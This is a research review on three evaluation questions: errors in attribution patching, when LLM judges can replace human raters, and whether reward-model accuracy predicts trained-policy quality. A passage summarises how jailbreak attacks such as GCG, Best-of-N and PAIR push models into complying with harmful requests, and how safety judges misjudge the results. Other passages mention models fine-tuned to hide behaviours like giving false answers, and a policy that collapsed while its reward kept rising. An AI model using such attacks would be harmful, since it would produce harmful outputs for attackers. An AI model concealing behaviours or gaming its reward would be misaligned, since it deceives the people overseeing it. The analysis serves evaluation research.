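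The choice of output measure can also make attribution patching useless. The ACDC paper recommends the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so before any patch it is at its minimum, where the slope is zero. Attribution patching uses that slope to estimate each connection's effect, so every estimate is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other measures.

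### Where the error comes from

The largest term that attribution patching leaves out is usually the next one in the Taylor expansion, ½*f*″(*a*)*δ*². For an activation with many numbers, this becomes ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *H* is the *Hessian*, the table of all second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use it to define a reliability score:

*R* = |½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / |estimate|.

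A score near zero means the omitted term is small compared with the estimate. At a score of about 1, the term is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Adding the term also gives a corrected estimate.

In the sigmoid example, the omitted term is −0.08, four times the estimate of −0.02, so the score is 4, a clear warning. The correction helps much less. It moves the estimate only to −0.10, while the true change is −0.88, because the curve bends too much between 6 and −2 for its slope and curvature at 6 to predict the change well. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the result is −0.92.

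The test used 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M and counted an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of those it flagged were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those it did not flag. The score is therefore fairly good for screening estimates but unreliable for judging any single one.

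The next table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads. Each error is an average over the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The last column shows results from averaging gradients at ten points between the two activation values.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Ten gradients |
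|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not run | not run |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. In the other, Pythia on IOI, it more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for a single step.

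None of the methods helped much on factual prompts, which is odd because averaged gradients must converge on the exact effect if the function is smooth and there are enough points between the two values. On GPT-2 they nearly do. On the factual prompts, two quite different refinements left almost the same very large error. The function may change too abruptly for ten points to capture, but it seems at least as likely that the estimates and the exact patching were measuring slightly different things in those tests. If so, the errors in the first column come partly from that mismatch rather than from attribution patching.

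A bigger problem with the correction is how much compute it needs. A second backward pass, through the calculation of the gradient, yields the product *Hδ* without computing the whole Hessian. Zhang and Wang put the total at one forward and two backward passes. Unlike attribution patching, the correction needs these passes for each head on each prompt. Patching the same head exactly takes one forward pass, so anyone with enough compute to correct a head's estimate could measure the effect instead. Correcting only the flagged heads doesn't solve this, because the score used to flag them also requires *Hδ*. Zhang and Wang report that selective correction achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, but this seems to leave out the compute for the scores. The correction takes much less compute than averaging ten gradients per head, which they estimate at 25 GPU-days per task for models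 with 8 billion parameters or more, but the comparison with exact patching matters more. In a later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use the compute for exact patches instead, and use the errors these reveal to adjust the other estimates.

Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that the error comes mostly from the network downstream of the patched component, and that earlier fixes were incomplete because they addressed only the component itself. This is hard to dispute for attention heads, because a head's output goes directly into the residual stream, so any curvature must come from later layers.

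The evidence is weaker for neurons. A neuron applies a curved function to its input. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the whole network's output, and found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's (*r* = 0.04). But by the chain rule, the neuron's own contribution to the total is its curvature multiplied by the slope of everything downstream. Leaving out that slope, which differs from neuron to neuron, could produce a large gap and a weak correlation even if the downstream network were perfectly linear. Another of their results suggests that the downstream network is often close to linear. The correction removed 56–67% of the error when they patched a neuron's input but only 2–7% when they patched its output, which they attribute to the near-linearity of what follows. If most of the error came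 from later layers, patching the output should have left about as much error to correct. Kramár and colleagues already patch neurons at the output because the estimates are better there.

The claim also doesn't count against AtP*, which Zhang and Wang left out of their main comparison because it works on different components. AtP*'s fix for saturation applies to queries and keys, where the saturating softmax comes immediately after the patched node.

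Zhang and Wang's estimates again match the exact rankings better than the exact magnitudes. On factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the average error on the top five heads was 52%, yet Kendall's tau between the estimated and exact rankings was 0.72, the highest they report. The lowest was 0.35, in Pythia-410M. On IOI in GPT-2, the top 20 heads by estimate included 19 of the 20 with the largest exact effects. The missing head was 7th by exact effect and 27th by estimate, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 would have left it out of the explanation. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

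### Two robot-control models

All the results so far come from language models with broadly similar designs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tried both kinds of patching on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that predict a robot's next movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using a synonym, reversing a direction ("left" for "right") or deleting the whole text. For each alteration, they ran the model on the altered instruction, restored one layer's attention output to its value under the original instruction, and measured whether the predicted movement came closer to a recorded demonstration.

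In GR00T N1.7, estimated and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972, so attribution patching was an excellent proxy for both the size and the order of the effects. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison covered roughly 100 effects in GR00T and 60 in π0.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

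Attribution patching failed worst in π0.5 when it got the direction of an effect wrong. In four layers, restoring the original activation brought the movement much closer to the demonstration (a strongly negative effect), but the estimates were zero or slightly positive, which would mean no change or slight harm. Without these cases, the Spearman correlation rises to 0.25 but the Pearson correlation stays at about 0.10, so wrong directions are only part of the problem. The estimates were also too small for most layers, especially early ones, where more of the network lies between the patch and the output.

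A layer's whole attention output is a coarse component, and Kramár and colleagues were unsure about attribution patching for components of that kind. Coarseness can't be the full explanation, though, since Wulff and Cangelosi patched the same kind of component in both models, using the same robot tasks and alterations. GR00T passes the instruction to its movement generator through separate attention layers, while π0.5's movement generator shares its attention with the language model that reads the instruction. The models also differ in their underlying language model, the size of the movement generator and their training, and two models are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

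Two models are enough to show that good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another, but they give almost no information about how often the method fails. Even if these were a random sample of robot-control models, one failure in two would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Wulff and Cangelosi also used the attribution results to choose which layers to patch exactly, so their comparison can't rule out important layers that the estimates missed. A check on a third model would need to include layers with low estimates, and patching every layer would probably be feasible. GR00T's movement generator has only 32 layers, so patching each one takes 32 runs per example.

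## When can a language-model judge stand in for human raters?

Researchers can check an attribution patching estimate by computing the exact effect, but they can't check an LLM judge this way because the reference is people's opinions, and people disagree. They therefore first used the rate at which people agree with each other as the standard for a good enough judge. The evidence so far suggests that a capable judge can often label ordinary outputs about as well as one more human annotator. The case for relying on a judge is much weaker for rare harms, comparisons between systems and the outputs of attacks.

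The standard goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared LLM judges' choices between chatbot answers with people's choices. These came from 58 experts on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, and from thousands of users on Chatbot Arena. Strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper concluded that LLM judges were a scalable way to approximate human preferences.

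A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still make very different errors. Many researchers took equal agreement as a reason to replace human raters, because replacing one expert with another already changes almost a fifth of the labels. But suppose that most experts would prefer one answer in each pair, and that each expert chooses it 90% of the time, with errors at random. Two experts then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A judge that chooses the preferred answer 90% of the time also agrees with each expert on 82% of pairs, even if all its errors favour the longer answer. Most of the experts' errors would cancel in a vote, but the judge's would not. A perfect judge would agree with each expert on 90% of pairs, so the rate at which experts agree with each other isn't a ceiling for judges.

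Later work often applied the standard loosely. In SummEval, a summarization benchmark, annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used SummEval to validate LLM judges. The judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and only one of the papers used the original definition of fluency. A correlation between judge and annotators is weaker evidence that the judge can replace them when they have done different tasks.

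### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the informal comparison with people into a statistical test. It needs a small group of annotators who have all labelled the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how well that annotator's label and the judge's label match the labels of the remaining annotators. The judge wins the item if its label matches better, loses it if the annotator's label matches better, and otherwise ties.
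3. Test whether the judge's losses exceed its wins by less than a tolerance, *ε*.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of them.

Let *ρ*ₕ be the share of items on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge, and *ρ*ⱼ the share on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator. Ties count towards both, so the difference *ρ*ₕ − *ρ*ⱼ is the share of losses minus the share of wins. The judge passes against this annotator if the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that

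*ρ*ₕ − *ρ*ⱼ ≥ *ε*.

The tolerance is the loss of quality that researchers accept in return for cheaper labels. With a tolerance of zero, a judge would have to be demonstrably better than the annotator to pass, and one that was exactly as good would pass only about 5% of the time. Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger tolerance for experts than for crowdworkers, because replacing experts saves more money. This makes economic sense, but it makes the test most lenient where researchers had the best reasons to pay for expertise.

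*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used the test to justify two judges. Both evaluated descriptions of what individual neurons in a language model respond to. In a matching task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked which of five descriptions explained why a neuron had become active on a piece of text. In a head-to-head task, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better of two descriptions. Three graduate students labelled 50 cases for each task, and the tolerance was 0.15.

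In the matching task, the judge beat the annotators in 19% of comparisons, lost 11% and tied the rest. It passed against two of the three students, which was enough. In the head-to-head task, it won 11.5% of comparisons and lost 10.3%, and it passed against all three students.

With only 50 items, a judge has to do almost as well as the annotator in the sample to pass. Passing requires ruling out a 15-point deficit, and at these rates the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. So these passes are good evidence that the judges label such cases about as well as a typical graduate student.

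A useless judge can pass the test if one label is rare. Suppose three people label 50 chatbot outputs and all flag the same two as harmful. A judge that never flags anything loses to each person on two items and ties on the other 48. Its deficit is 4 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of about 9, so it passes against all three at a tolerance of 15 points. Researchers can prevent this by giving the rare label more weight or by testing harmful and harmless outputs separately, but both methods require more than two harmful outputs. A judge that guesses will also pass, given enough items, if the people are guessing too, because it does as well as any of them.

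*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement is meaningfully lower in the mixed panel than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended most on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human labels from 20 datasets and found similar variation. Reliability depended on the property being rated, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Passing on one task is therefore weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

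### Are judges of attacks no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that LLM judges do little better than chance, on average, at deciding whether an attack on a model has succeeded. If this is true, many published attack success rates are unreliable.

The researchers randomly chose 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used five attacks to try to make four open-weight models comply: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B.

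| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the harmful request unchanged and samples many responses |
| GCG | Appends a string to the request and adjusts it, token by token, to make the victim more likely to start by agreeing |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Does the same, but also uses a judge's scores to adjust the string |
| Best-of-N (BoN) | Makes random changes to the request's characters, samples up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a judge considers most likely to be harmful |
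| PAIR | Uses a second language model to rewrite the request in response to feedback from the victim and a judge |

The StrongREJECT judge then scored every output, and people labelled only outputs it had flagged as harmful. They rated each from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. This definition of harm is broad, since it includes partial answers with caveats and instructions that would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves, hired annotators to label another 4,272, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges from 2024: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

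Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the total as 6,442 labels in one place and as 6,642, the sum of the two batches, elsewhere. It describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that outputs become rarer as the harm rating rises. If so, only 22% of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. The paper also gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

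The researchers balanced the outputs behind these averages so that half were harmful for each attack and victim, so guessing would score 50%. The main balanced set had 2,746 outputs. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for a flag did not help much. On Llama's outputs, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one was between 48% (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 64% (for GCG). Accuracy also varied with the type of harm and was slightly lower for the smaller victims. The results for single combinations of attack and victim are noisy, though. Each had about 137 outputs on average, so the standard error is about 4 points and 45% accuracy is hard to distinguish from guessing.

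The headline claim is too strong because all these accuracies were measured only on outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT misclassified the harmless ones, so other judges are likely to misclassify them too. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. A first judge flags 450 of the harmful outputs and 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones. A second judge has the same error rates, and most of its errors are on the same outputs, so it flags 428 of those 450 and 380 of those 475. The second judge's accuracy is about 95% on all 10,000 outputs, but 57.5% on a balanced sample of the outputs that the first judge flagged, because it is right on 95% of the harmful ones and only 20% of the harmless ones.

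The second judge in this example is clearly better than a coin flip, since about 49% of the outputs it flags are harmful, compared with 5% of all outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't show how its four judges would do on all outputs, because nobody labelled the ones that StrongREJECT passed. Leaving those out was sensible, since most attempts end in obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget, but the headline should have been about flagged outputs.

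The paper's evidence on attack success rates is stronger, because researchers need only the flagged outputs to find out how many successes are false. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its outputs. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, an attack that samples 10,000 harmless responses will get about ten false flags and almost certainly count as a success. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision. In its leading example, BoN had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

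The correction is rough because it ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed, so it can only lower the success rate. It also treats each success as if it depended on a single flagged output. At a precision of 22%, one flagged output has a 22% chance of being harmful, but five independent ones have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful output. So the paper's advice to collect several flagged outputs for each request is sound, as long as people check some of them.

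Asking more judges is not a substitute for this check. The researchers measured agreement among the judges as

*S* = 1 − *H*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of judges that call an output harmful and *H* is the entropy of that split in bits. With four judges, *S* is 1 if they are unanimous, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. In another test, the researchers selected outputs on which all the other judges were wrong and looked at the remaining one. One judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30%, and a third's from 51% to 23%. If their errors were independent, accuracy should have stayed about the same. Selecting flagged outputs probably exaggerates the overlap, but a panel of judges clearly can't be trusted just because its members agree.

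### Why other studies report high agreement

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also validated a judge of attacks, with a very different result. Three experts labelled each of 50 randomly sampled responses per type of attack. GPT-4o agreed with the majority label on 98.3% of responses, compared with 99.1% agreement among the experts.

Much of the gap probably comes from sampling. A random sample includes the refusals that *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out, and refusals are easy to recognise. GPT-4o labelled an average of 23.7% of attacks as successful against a model with no defence, and 3.3% against one with the defence that Yin and colleagues propose. A judge that called every response safe would therefore agree with people on roughly 76% of responses from the undefended model and 97% from the defended one. Agreement of 98.3% would be impressive on the undefended model's responses,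 but almost worthless as evidence of the judge's accuracy on the defended model's. The corresponding error rate of 1.7% is also small relative to a success rate of 23.7%, but about half of 3.3%.

Agreement also depends on whether the judge and the human raters use the same definition of harm. Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the experts nearly the same instructions, which were to call a response harmful if it materially helped with the harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared existing judges, each using its own definition of harm, against human ratings of compliance, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as harmful rather than what an output contains.

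The effect of the judge's strength is less clear. Yin and colleagues tried seven general-purpose models. All agreed with the experts on at least 93% of responses, and the choice among them changed agreement by about five points. But none of them is a small specialised classifier, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Running GPT-4o, or a current model, on the 6,642 labelled outputs would show how much of the gap is due to the judges.

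*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) seems to show a very large effect of judge strength. Three LLM judges and 19 undergraduates decided whether answers to 40 competition maths problems were correct. When the judges had to answer immediately, their agreement with the students (kappa) was 0.07. When they could first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.48, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, about the same as the students' 84%.

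But Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 answers so that the immediate verdicts would be right on half of them, which guaranteed an accuracy near 50%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* produced a similar effect by selecting outputs that had fooled another judge. Reasoning clearly helped on these 40 answers, but it would probably help less on a random sample. The study is better evidence that judges with time to reason can match undergraduates on this task.

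Agreement also depends on the task, even when the judges and annotators stay the same. When Yin and colleagues had judges decide whether a chatbot had refused a harmless request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the experts on 89.6% of responses, and GPT-4o agreed on 89.2%. The experts' agreement with each other also fell, to 90.4%, so this question seems harder for both the judges and the experts.

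### Biases that agreement can hide

Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. Position bias is the easiest to deal with. Avrahamy and colleagues ran every head-to-head comparison twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted a win only if both runs agreed. Swapping doesn't help with length or authorship, because these don't change with the order.

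Superficial style can greatly affect judges' preferences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which an apologetic opening shifted them by up to 98%. Fluent explanations may also mislead judges. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school maths problems, given by the open-weight model Tulu 3.1 8B, that judges had accepted when they saw only the answer. When the judges also saw the model's explanations, they rejected 72% of these answers from a version trained on example answers, but only 60% after further training on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong explanations more convincing. But the model's accuracy also rose during training, so the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

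Judges can also use the wrong criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that LLM judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the instructions, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. If well-written answers also tend to be relevant in the validation set, the scores of a judge that measures fluency can correlate well with people's ratings of relevance, but the judge will give high relevance scores to fluent answers that are beside the point.

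Self-preference is hard to identify without human labels because a judge that rates its own family's answers highly may be right. Even with human votes, as in Han and Kim's experiment, it is unclear why the larger Claude judges overrated an older Claude model. They may have favored a style that Claude models share, but the effect on the ranking is the same whatever the reason.

Self-preference could also have affected Avrahamy and colleagues' results, because Gemini models both wrote the new method's descriptions and judged the head-to-head comparisons. On text that activated the neurons moderately, the new method won 63–69% of comparisons against a baseline whose descriptions came from another research group. It also did well there against a baseline whose descriptions Gemini had written, so self-preference can't explain the whole result. But it could explain part of the margin over the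 other group's descriptions. The Alternative Annotator Test can't rule this out, because it counts the judge's losses without checking which method they favour.

The instructions for these comparisons may have introduced another bias. The judge was supposed to prefer a description if any one of its themes explained the example, without penalising it for covering other themes. This favours descriptions that list many themes, as the new method's often do. The students followed the same protocol, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule out this bias.

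### Checking the final label

Many studies combine several judge decisions into one result. If a second judge works on the first judge's output, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right only 81% of the time. Errors can also cancel out, so the accuracy of the separate steps doesn't determine the accuracy of the final label. Researchers have to compare the final label with people's labels.

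Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) do this unusually openly in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They study models that learned a hidden behaviour during fine-tuning, such as giving false answers. They train small add-ons, called adapters, that make such a model describe its own behaviour, and compare their adapter, SAR, with an earlier one, IA.

One judge decides whether a response describes the true behaviour. If it doesn't, two more judge calls classify the failure. The most harmful failure is a hallucination, in which the model confidently describes a behaviour it doesn't have. If the response does describe the true behaviour, another judge decides whether the description is broad ("I tend to say things that are not true") or narrow, meaning it only repeats something from the training examples.

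Six raters labelled samples of these responses without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which adapter had produced them. They were the first author, three volunteers and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The samples contained extra responses from rare categories, so Kutsyk and Zieliński weighted the results to match the full data. Kappa between the judges and the raters' majority was 0.53 for matching the true behaviour, 0.38 for hallucinations and 0.15 for broad or narrow descriptions. The corrections changed some of the results considerably:

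| Result | LLM judges | Corrected with raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all raters | IA 59%, SAR 29% | IA 59%, SAR 35% |
| Hallucination rate, volunteers only | IA 59%, SAR 29% | IA 51%, SAR 40% |
| Broad descriptions of the false-answers behaviour, out of 500 responses | IA 0, SAR 420 | IA close to 0, SAR about 110–150 |
| Broad descriptions by a model trained to name former German cities, out of 500 responses | IA 37, SAR 13 | IA about 4, SAR about 11 |

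SAR still hallucinates less than IA in every version, and in six of the seven settings with a hidden behaviour, the same adapter still describes the true behaviour more often. But the raters' labels imply that SAR reduces hallucinations by about 20–40%, whereas the paper reports that it "roughly halves" them. In the German-cities setting, the correction reverses which adapter gives broad descriptions more often. The first author and the two AI raters agreed with each other (kappas of 0.64 to 0.66) more than any of them agreed with the first judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that a stronger judge would have made fewer errors.

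The correction for hallucinations is also incomplete because it assumes that the first judge correctly identified which responses were wrong. The raters checked how later judge calls had sorted those responses. But of the responses in the sample that the first judge accepted as correct, the human majority agreed on only 64%. Some of the rest may have been hallucinations, which the corrected rates leave out.

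For its main metric, the paper samples five responses to each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if the first judge accepts any of them. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect responses, a prompt with five incorrect responses has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of counting as a success. At an error rate of 10%, the chance is 41%. Kutsyk and Zieliński corrected the success rates for single responses but not for prompts, so the main metric has not yet been validated against human labels.

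## Does a reward model that predicts preferences train a better model?

A reward model that often disagrees with people usually trains a poor policy. Among reasonably accurate reward models, though, accuracy only weakly predicts which one will train the best policy, and an accurate reward model can still ruin the policy it trains. Accuracy predicts results much better when developers use the reward model only to choose among finished answers.

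### From preferences to scores

Most developers fit the reward model to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer *A* is

exp(*r*(*A*)) / [exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*))] = *σ*(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)),

where *σ* is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters. If *A* leads by one point, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Training minimises the average of

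loss = log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen))),

which is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice people actually made. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it trails by two points.

Researchers measure ranking accuracy on pairs held out of the training data. *RewardBench 2* makes the test harder for most prompts by setting one correct answer against three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Unlike the loss, accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 5.

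The quality of the resulting policy, the second reference for this pair, also depends on how developers use the scores. In *best-of-N sampling*, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, which leaves the policy unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times, so the policy's answers change during training.

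### The first direct tests

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true preferences and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much optimising a policy for the proxy's scores improved the policy's "true" score, as a share of the improvement from optimising for the true scores directly. They then compared this share with the proxy's accuracy.

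The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Policies from almost equally accurate reward models could differ widely. Under PPO, picking the most accurate proxy worked about as well on average as always getting the second-best of the nine policies.

These correlations may be too optimistic. Random flips imitate careless annotators, whose errors partly cancel out. But real reward models often share a systematic error, such as scoring long answers too highly, which a policy can learn to exploit. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

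The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when it was measured on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, and best-of-N sampling results when it was measured on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO changes the policy more, so the policy soon writes mostly good answers and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from better ones. On maths prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

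Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models by using each to train a language model and having people judge the results. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For every reward model, they paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the copies with each other and with the original model, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

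Only five of the nine copies scored higher than the original. The copy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest. Of the metrics that Frick and colleagues tried, plain accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted a copy's score, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with the copy's score. This makes sense, because training requires a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt from the same model. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the copies' scores.

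With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared a dozen metrics across a dozen domains, so the highest correlation is probably due partly to luck. The negative result for RewardBench is weak evidence because they picked reward models that did well on it, which left little variation in the scores. Because DPO trained on answers the original model had written beforehand, the experiment resembles best-of-N sampling more than reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may have different requirements.

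### Selecting answers and training on scores

*RewardBench 2* tested both uses. For best-of-N sampling, 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. This strong correlation is unsurprising because the benchmark and best-of-N sampling involve nearly the same problem, finding the best answer in a small set.

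For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO to train the same model with each of 17 reward models. The benchmark identified some poor reward models, but among those that matched the policy, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results were considerably worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts from those in the PPO run. The base model mismatch did the most damage. Because of these mismatches, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

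The matched reward models may look similar partly because of how the researchers reported the results. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and kept the best version of the policy from any point in training. A developer can do this only by measuring the policy's quality during training, which is the expensive reference. Without those measurements, reward models that performed similarly here might produce policies of different quality.

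### Tests from 2026

More recent tests have mostly found weak correlations. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of human preferences. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and in some settings negative, even though the researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two alternative benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. The pattern of these values suggests that the comparison covered only six reward models, in which case none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

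Many developers now use an LLM judge as the reward, with a list of criteria for each prompt. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) picked 12 judges to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. The reference verdicts came from three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also graded the trained policies. Plesner and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference verdicts using the F₁ score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

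Agreement identified a very weak judge but did not distinguish between two judges with higher scores. LFM2 24B, with an F₁ of 0.54 on hard medical questions, trained poor policies and left the smallest Qwen3 model worse than before training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F₁ of about 0.76 on these questions, but Gemma trained one of the best policies, while Qwen3 8B, judging answers from a copy of itself, left that copy worse than before training.

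Plesner and colleagues also evaluated a rule of picking the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference on at least 80% of criteria, or the cheapest overall if none did. On average, the resulting policies scored 2.7 points below the best available. On the mixed set of medical questions, they scored 6.2 points below it and achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B every time scored only one point below the best on average, but the researchers chose that judge after seeing the training results. Either approach saves a lot of money. Gemma graded 1,000 medical tasks for $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

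Large differences in agreement can still matter. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The classifier's F₁ against GPT-4o's labels was 0.84, compared with 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the smaller judge also scored higher, at 0.643 against 0.594. But the smaller judge gave probabilities as rewards, while the larger one gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the finer scale may have helped as well.

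*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result. It compared two *generative* reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between two answers. Their accuracy was almost identical on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. *R-Align* then used each to train Qwen3-8B in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

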